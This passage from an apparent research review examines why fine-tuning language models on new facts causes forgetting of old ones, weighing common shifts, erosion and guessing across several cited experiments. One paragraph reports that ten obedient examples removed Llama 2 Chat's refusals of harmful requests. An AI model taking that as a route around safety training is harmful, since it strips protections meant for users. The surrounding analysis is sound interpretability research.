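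Self-distillation could test interference more specifically if the penalty covered only some real places, such as towns in Italy and Spain. If interference is local, the penalty should give the most protection to held-out places whose keys are closest to those of the covered towns. If the penalty instead suppresses a general habit or a common shift, it should protect places elsewhere about as well.

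### How far the old representations move

Kaplan and colleagues also looked for traces of interference inside the model. For each held-out place, they compared the hidden representation at the last token of its name before fine-tuning, $H_0$, with the representation at a later point, $H_i$. They did this at layer 14, the middle of the network, and defined drift as the average of

$$1-\cos(H_0,H_i).$$

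Drift rose to about 5% in the first epoch, as the model learned the question format. It then kept rising to about 11% with name-like entities but stayed near 5% with identifier entities. It also stayed near 5% when the model learned name-like entities with self-distillation.

This is stronger evidence for interference than the success of self-distillation alone. Identifiers and self-distillation avoid forgetting in very different ways, but both left the old representations about equally undisturbed. Kaplan and colleagues attribute the additional 6 points of drift to overlap between old and new entities. However, the evidence is a correlation across three conditions, and the drift could be a side effect of whatever damaged the answers. An experimenter could test for causation by restoring Milan's original representation at layer 14 of the fine-tuned model and checking whether the model answers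 "Italy" again.

Kaplan and colleagues also report several other measures for name-like entities. The last two rows of the table compare a new place with a real place in the same country.

| Measure | Before | After ordinary fine-tuning | After self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in similarity between held-out places | 0 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Average change in similarity between held-out and new places | 0 | −0.09 | about 0 |
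| Correlation between the current ranking of answers for the new place and the original ranking for the real one | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Share of likely answer tokens that the two places have in common | 45% | 17% | 36% |

They take the first row as evidence that the old representations moved relative to one another instead of all moving together. But a common shift also changes cosine similarities. Suppose the held-out representations all have length 1 and a similarity of 0.65 to one another, and training adds the same vector to each, with length 0.5 and perpendicular to them all. The differences between the representations stay the same, but the similarity between any two rises to $(0.65+0.25)/1.25=0.72$, a change of 0.07, and drift reaches $1-1/\sqrt{1.25}\approx10.6\%$. Both figures are about what Kaplan and colleagues measured. The starting similarity of 0.65 is only an illustration,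 but the example shows that these two measures can't rule out a common shift.

The other rows are hard to interpret for a different reason, which is that their results seem to conflict. In the second row, new and old places moved apart inside the model, which Kaplan and colleagues interpret as new clusters pushing old representations aside. In the third, the rankings of answers became more alike, which they interpret as old and new places converging in the model's output. They count both results as support for interference. But in the fourth row, the current lists of likely answers became less alike. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares full sets of probabilities, also shows the outputs becoming less alike. It ended at 0.68 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.63 after self-distillation.

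Representations can move apart while outputs converge, so the results don't contradict one another. But if a change in either direction counts as support, the measures are a weak test of the hypothesis. Moving apart could even help prevent forgetting, since pushing representations apart reduced it in small networks in the early 1990s. The ranking measure and the Jensen–Shannon divergence also compare the new places' current outputs with the old places' original outputs, so they can't detect damage to the fine-tuned model's answer about Milan.

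Measuring each held-out place separately would be more informative than these averages. An experimenter could subtract the average movement of all the held-out places, to remove any shift they share, and then measure how far each one still moved. If localised interference is the cause, the places that were closest to the new entities before training should have the most remaining movement, and the model should forget them most often.

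## Whether the old facts are erased or only out of reach

When a fine-tuned model says Milan is in Greece, the right answer may be gone from its parameters, or it may still be there but score lower than the wrong one. Accuracy is the same in both cases, because it depends only on which answer scores highest.

Suppose a model's scores for Milan are 6 for Italy, 3 for Spain and 2 for Japan, and developers fine-tune it on new places that are all in Asia. One possible result is a common shift, where training adds 5 points to every Asian country whenever a question asks where a place is. Japan then scores 7 and the model answers Japan, but Italy is still 3 points ahead of Spain, and subtracting the 5 points would correct Milan and all the other old places at once. Another possible result is fact-specific erosion, where training lowers Italy to 2 and raises Spain to 4 for Milan alone. In that case,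 no adjustment that treats all places alike can correct Milan without making other answers wrong.

If new facts displaced old ones because capacity was limited, the old facts are gone, and training on other material can't bring them back. If the model has learned to guess, it still holds the old facts. Interference can hide facts or destroy them. So if the model recovers old facts without seeing them again, limited capacity was not the cause, but learned guessing or interference could be.

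### Facts that return after training on other facts

*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) starts with an example from safety training. Llama 2 7B-Chat refused every harmful request in a standard test. After training on ten examples that made it completely obedient, it refused none. Training on ten refusals then brought the refusal rate back to about 99%. Safety training typically uses more than 100,000 examples, and ten are too few to teach all of that again, so most of the original training must have survived.

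They then looked for the same effect with facts. They pretrained a model from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps of this fine-tuning, accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

To find out what the model still stored, they took copies of it at many points during fine-tuning. They trained each copy for one epoch on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. This extra training couldn't teach the model the test answers, because one person's birthday can't be inferred from another's. Accuracy was close to 100% for copies from the first 150 steps and 96% for the copy from the end of fine-tuning. Without the extra training, the final accuracy was 11%.

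Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting and attribute it to a loss of "task alignment", the model's ability to apply what it knows to a given type of question. The weight changes support this explanation, since the first 150 training steps on the new people moved the weights in much the same directions as the original question training had. Freezing the lowest layers, where later changes differed most from those directions, raised the final accuracy to as much as 44%.

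The experiment shows that accuracy can fall by almost 90 points while the model loses only about 4% of the facts. It doesn't show what makes the rest inaccessible, or whether the model can recover them without any practice on old questions.

### How a common shift hides facts

In experiments by Palit and colleagues, old facts came back while the model trained only on new ones. They pretrained an eight-layer transformer on two groups of 2,000 invented people, A and B. For each attribute, such as employer, they randomly split the possible answers into two halves and drew group A's answers from one half and group B's from the other. They then fine-tuned the model on 500 new people whose answers all came from group B's half.

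Recall of group B's facts changed little at first, but recall of group A's fell to 12% before the model had learned most of the new facts. Group A's recall partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, then slowly declined. At the low point, the correct employer still ranked first among the employers in its own half for 86% of group A's facts. The model could still match most of the people in group A to their employers, but it scored the new people's employers higher. In a version with feed-forward layers, recall of group A's facts fell to 53%, recovered to 93% and then declined to 75%.

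There was no collapse when the new people's answers came from both halves, only a slow decline in both groups.

Palit and colleagues reproduced all three phases in a simple associative memory. Each fact has a key

$$k_i=\sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i,$$

where $\mu$ is a direction that all the keys share, $e_i$ is a random direction specific to fact $i$, and $\alpha$ sets how much the keys have in common. For questions about places, the shared part might represent the fact that the question asks for a country. The memory multiplies the key by one matrix to get a hidden state, rescales that state to a fixed length, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to score the answers. The rescaling is called normalisation, and transformers do it in every layer.

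Training on new facts then affects an old fact in four steps:

1. **The old states move together.** Each new fact pushes the old fact's hidden state $h_a$ in proportion to the overlap between their keys, which is close to $\alpha$ for every pair. The state therefore changes at a rate of about $-\alpha\bar\delta$, where $\bar\delta$ is the average error on the new facts. At first the model spreads its guesses over both halves of the answers, while all the right ones lie in one half, so the errors agree on a push towards that half.
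2. **Normalisation amplifies the shift.** Because the length is fixed, a larger shared part leaves less room for the part that identifies the fact. This initially helps the model with the new facts too, since their own parts still point to wrong answers.
3. **Training reverses the shift.** Once the model has learned the new facts individually, their own parts point to the right answers and the shift gets in the way. Training shrinks it, and the old facts benefit because they share the same direction.
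4. **Individual damage builds up.** The specific parts of the keys also overlap slightly, some positively and some negatively. These overlaps push each old fact in its own direction, and nothing reverses the pushes.

The size of the shift, $s$, grows when $\sigma\bar\gamma_{\text{sh}}-s\bar\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ is positive and shrinks when it is negative. Here $\sigma$ is the size of the individual parts, $\bar\gamma_{\text{sh}}$ measures how much the shared direction favours the right answers to the new facts over the model's current predictions, and $\bar\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ measures the same for the individual parts. $\bar\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ starts negative, which makes the shift grow, and turns positive as the model learns the new facts. By then $\bar\gamma_{\text{sh}}$ is close to zero, so the shift shrinks. Without normalisation, the $\bar\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ term disappears and the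 model never recovers the old facts.

Palit and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the part of the weight change that acts on the shared direction. At the low point, this raised the simple memory's accuracy on group A from 17% to 100%. After about 1,000 steps, it raised accuracy only from 55% to 91%, so by then 9% of the facts had damage that this removal couldn't undo. In the transformer, subtracting the average change in the answer scores from each old fact's scores eliminated the collapse.

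The common shift is interference, because it spreads through overlapping keys, but it isn't local. It affects every fact that shares the common direction, regardless of how similar the entities are. The erosion, by contrast, is local. When the simple memory got one of group A's facts wrong, it gave the answer of the new fact with the closest key twice as often as that of a randomly chosen new fact. Localised interference, unlike blind guessing, predicts this pattern.

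The shift also looks a lot like a learned guess. At the low point, 82% of the simple memory's answers about group A came from the new half, and it favoured the answers that were most common among the new facts. Behaviour cloning did not explain why guessing should override a fact the model still holds. A common shift does, because it raises the scores of the usual new answers for every question of that type. The timing also fits, because the shift comes before the model has learned most of the new facts, when guessing is most useful. A general habit of guessing and a common shift may be two descriptions of the same change in the weights.

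### The same effect in a pretrained language model

The simple memory and the small transformer were designed to meet the conditions for a common shift. To see whether the effect occurs in a model trained on real text, Palit and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They tracked 422 old facts, such as where a company has its headquarters. The model recalled 87% of these facts before fine-tuning.

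In one run, the new facts were random employers, birth cities, citizenships and languages for 250 invented people. In another, they were 1,415 facts about who manufactures real products, all unknown to the model. No new answer began with the same token as an old one, and the training data contained no old facts.

They also edited the model at several points. For each attention and feed-forward weight matrix, they calculated the total change since the start of fine-tuning and subtracted the largest single component of that change from the weights. This component maps one direction in the layer's input to one direction in its output, so it should contain much of what all the new facts have in common. It made up about 15% of a typical change, measured by squared size.

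| New facts | Training steps | Old facts recalled | Old facts recalled after the edit | New facts recalled | New facts recalled after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

In the run with invented people, recall of the old facts collapsed when the model had learned almost none of the new ones, then partly recovered. In the run with real products, recall kept falling even after the model had learned every new fact. Subtracting a random component of the same size made no difference in either run.

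Palit and colleagues attribute the contrast to whether a name helps predict the fact. An invented person's name gives no clue to the employer, so the model has to learn each fact individually, and the shift then becomes a hindrance. A product's name often does give a clue to its manufacturer, as with car models, so the shared direction keeps helping with the new facts and training puts no pressure on the model to reverse the shift. If this is right, the regularities that make new facts easier to learn also keep old ones inaccessible.

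The edit is strong evidence that many lost facts were still stored. It used no information about the old facts, yet after 400 steps it restored 24 of the 32 points lost by training on real products and 32 of the 49 lost by training on invented people. Reversing part of the training would not explain the whole recovery. When the unedited model had learned 34% of the product facts, it recalled 73% of the old ones, while an edited model with the same score on the product facts recalled 88%.

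Whether a common shift hid the facts is less certain. In the two small transformers, the effect of the edit at the low point was closely aligned with the common shift (cosine similarities of 0.75 and 0.97). After 1,200 steps the similarities had fallen to 0.22 and 0.49, so a late edit may also remove things other than the shift. The invented people also differ from the products in ways other than what their names reveal, and OLMo is the only pretrained model in the study.

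### Does the model stop attending to the name?

Dang and colleagues measured weaker attention to names, which could also stop a model from retrieving facts it still stores. If the answer depends more on the rest of the question, the model is answering without properly looking up the entity, which is close to the general habit proposed in the behaviour cloning explanation.

To test whether attention is a cause, they penalised changes in the outputs of the attention layers during training. Accuracy then fell much less on questions of the same type as the new facts, and on a set of real-world questions. But on the real-world questions, attention to the name fell even further than it had without the penalty, so stronger attention can't explain the smaller drop in accuracy there. The penalty limits changes in the content of the attention layers' outputs as well as in which tokens they attend to,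 so it is a broad constraint, rather like self-distillation.

The account also seems to conflict with Zucchet and colleagues' finding that attention patterns stayed stable while a network was forgetting. Part of the difference comes from the baselines. Zucchet and colleagues looked for changes from before fine-tuning, whereas Dang and colleagues compared models trained on new facts with one trained on known facts. Training on known facts strengthens attention to names. When Dang and colleagues trained this baseline model with the penalty, its attention to names was about 9% lower than after ordinary training. Some of the reported weakening therefore comes from attention rising in the baseline model rather than falling in the models trained on new facts.

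Other evidence also suggests that the damage is mainly to stored associations rather than to where the model attends. Palit and colleagues took their attention-only transformer at the low point and restored one group of weights at a time to its values before fine-tuning. Restoring the value and output matrices, which determine what an attention layer passes on, removed 84% of the common shift. Restoring the query and key matrices, which determine where it attends, removed only 11%. The run in which Qwen forgot just as much with its attention weights frozen also supports this explanation.

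The work on attention led to a recovery test, in which Dang and colleagues trained a model on unknown facts alone, then on a small batch of known facts. When the known facts made up 20% of the data, accuracy on other known people came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Training on the same examples in shuffled order worked less well. The recovery also extended to types of fact that the final batch didn't cover.

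The restored facts can't have been erased, which is evidence against a shortage of capacity. This evidence is weaker for long training, because these runs lasted three epochs by default. That was probably too few for the model to learn most of the new facts, so most of the damage may have been the early, reversible kind.

Their finding that unknown facts do far more harm when training includes no known facts of the same type also counts against the limited-capacity explanation, since the unknown facts take up the same space either way. A general habit or a common shift would explain the finding, because training then has no familiar answers to counteract either one. Localised interference explains it only if some of the known facts left out would have had keys close to those of the test facts.

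Dang and colleagues also studied how errors spread between types of question. They trained models on reasoning questions about unknown people, such as whether someone's birth year is odd, and tested them on variants about known people. Some variants kept most of the wording but changed the meaning, for example by asking whether the year is even, while others rephrased the original question.

| Wording of the test question | Meaning of the test question | Shared tokens | Loss of accuracy |
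|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 100% | 25.6% |
| Similar | Same | 97% | 18.8% |
| Similar | Different | 89% | 16.6% |
| Different | Same | 62% | 6.7% |
| Different | Different | 52% | 5.9% |

Changing the wording of the questions reduced the loss by about two thirds, while changing their meaning made little difference once the wording was fixed. In the simple memory, similarly worded questions have keys with a larger shared part, so a common shift should spread further between them. A habit of guessing in response to certain wording would give the same result. The experiment varied the questions but not the names, so it doesn't show whether entities with similar names are affected more.

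### Which kind of loss did the invented places cause?

Kaplan and colleagues' experiments with name-like and identifier entities are the main evidence for localised interference, so it matters whether a common shift could have produced their results. They ran these experiments under different conditions from those in which OLMo's recall collapsed.

| Condition | OLMo 2 1B | Qwen, real unknown facts | Qwen, invented places |
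|---|---|---|---|
| New answers | None begins like an old answer | Mostly the same countries and languages as the old answers | Real countries, evenly spread, or codes or invented countries in some runs |
| Familiar facts in the training data | None | Half of the examples | Included |
| Names hint at the answers | Products yes, invented people no | Probably often | No |

Most of these differences should make a lasting common shift smaller in Qwen. A common shift largely cancels when the new answers span the same countries as the old ones, and familiar places reduce it further. Because the countries can't be inferred from the invented names, any shift should also have shrunk once the model had learned the new facts, as it did with OLMo's invented people.

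The runs that paired places with random codes come closest to the OLMo conditions, because no code was the answer to an old question. The codes added at most 3 points to the loss, whichever kind of name the places had. If a common shift caused most of the lasting damage, the codes should have made that damage much worse.

The familiar places probably limited the shift in these runs. When Palit and colleagues replayed 16 of the 128 old facts in their simple memory during training, the lowest accuracy on the other old facts rose from 17% to 50%. Final accuracy on those facts rose only from 54% to 62%, because practising some facts does little to stop the erosion of others. So when a model practises familiar facts throughout training, much of the remaining loss is likely to be erosion, the local kind of interference.

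The timing in the run with real facts also suggests erosion. Accuracy fell as the model learned the new facts, whereas a common shift does most of its damage earlier and then tends to recede. The shift may not recede completely in this run, though, because a real town's name is often a clue to its country.

A narrower shift is harder to rule out. Name-like entities and all real place names may share a direction that identifiers lack. Training on name-like entities could then shift the model's outputs for Milan, Osaka and Nairobi together, while training on identifiers would still do little harm. The model still answered most questions about the familiar training places correctly, but this doesn't rule out such a shift. In the simple memory, training on a replayed fact stops correcting the shared direction once the specific part of the fact's own key is enough to produce the right answer.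 Such a shift would be hard to distinguish from a habit of guessing whenever a name looks ordinary.

Even when a model practises familiar facts during fine-tuning, the facts it gets wrong afterwards aren't necessarily erased. When Zheng and colleagues kept 20% of the old questions in the training data, accuracy on the old task ended at 77%, close to the 78% that Qwen reached after training on real unknown facts. But their model trained without any old questions still held 96% of the answers in recoverable form, and the one trained with 20% of them probably held at least as many.

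Kaplan and colleagues could distinguish these possibilities using the models they have already trained, if they kept them. For each country, they could average the change in its score over all the held-out places, then subtract that average from the country's score for each place. If this raised accuracy after training on a million name-like facts from 59% to nearly 98%, a shift shared by all real places would explain most of the loss. If accuracy stayed low, the damage would differ from place to place, which would point to erosion.

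Training the model for one more epoch on familiar places only, then testing it on the held-out ones, would show how many of the lost facts a little practice can bring back. Running SliCK again would show whether the model still produces any of the others under some prompts or in some random samples. Those it produces have only become harder to reach. A fact that never appears may be gone, although another method might still recover it.
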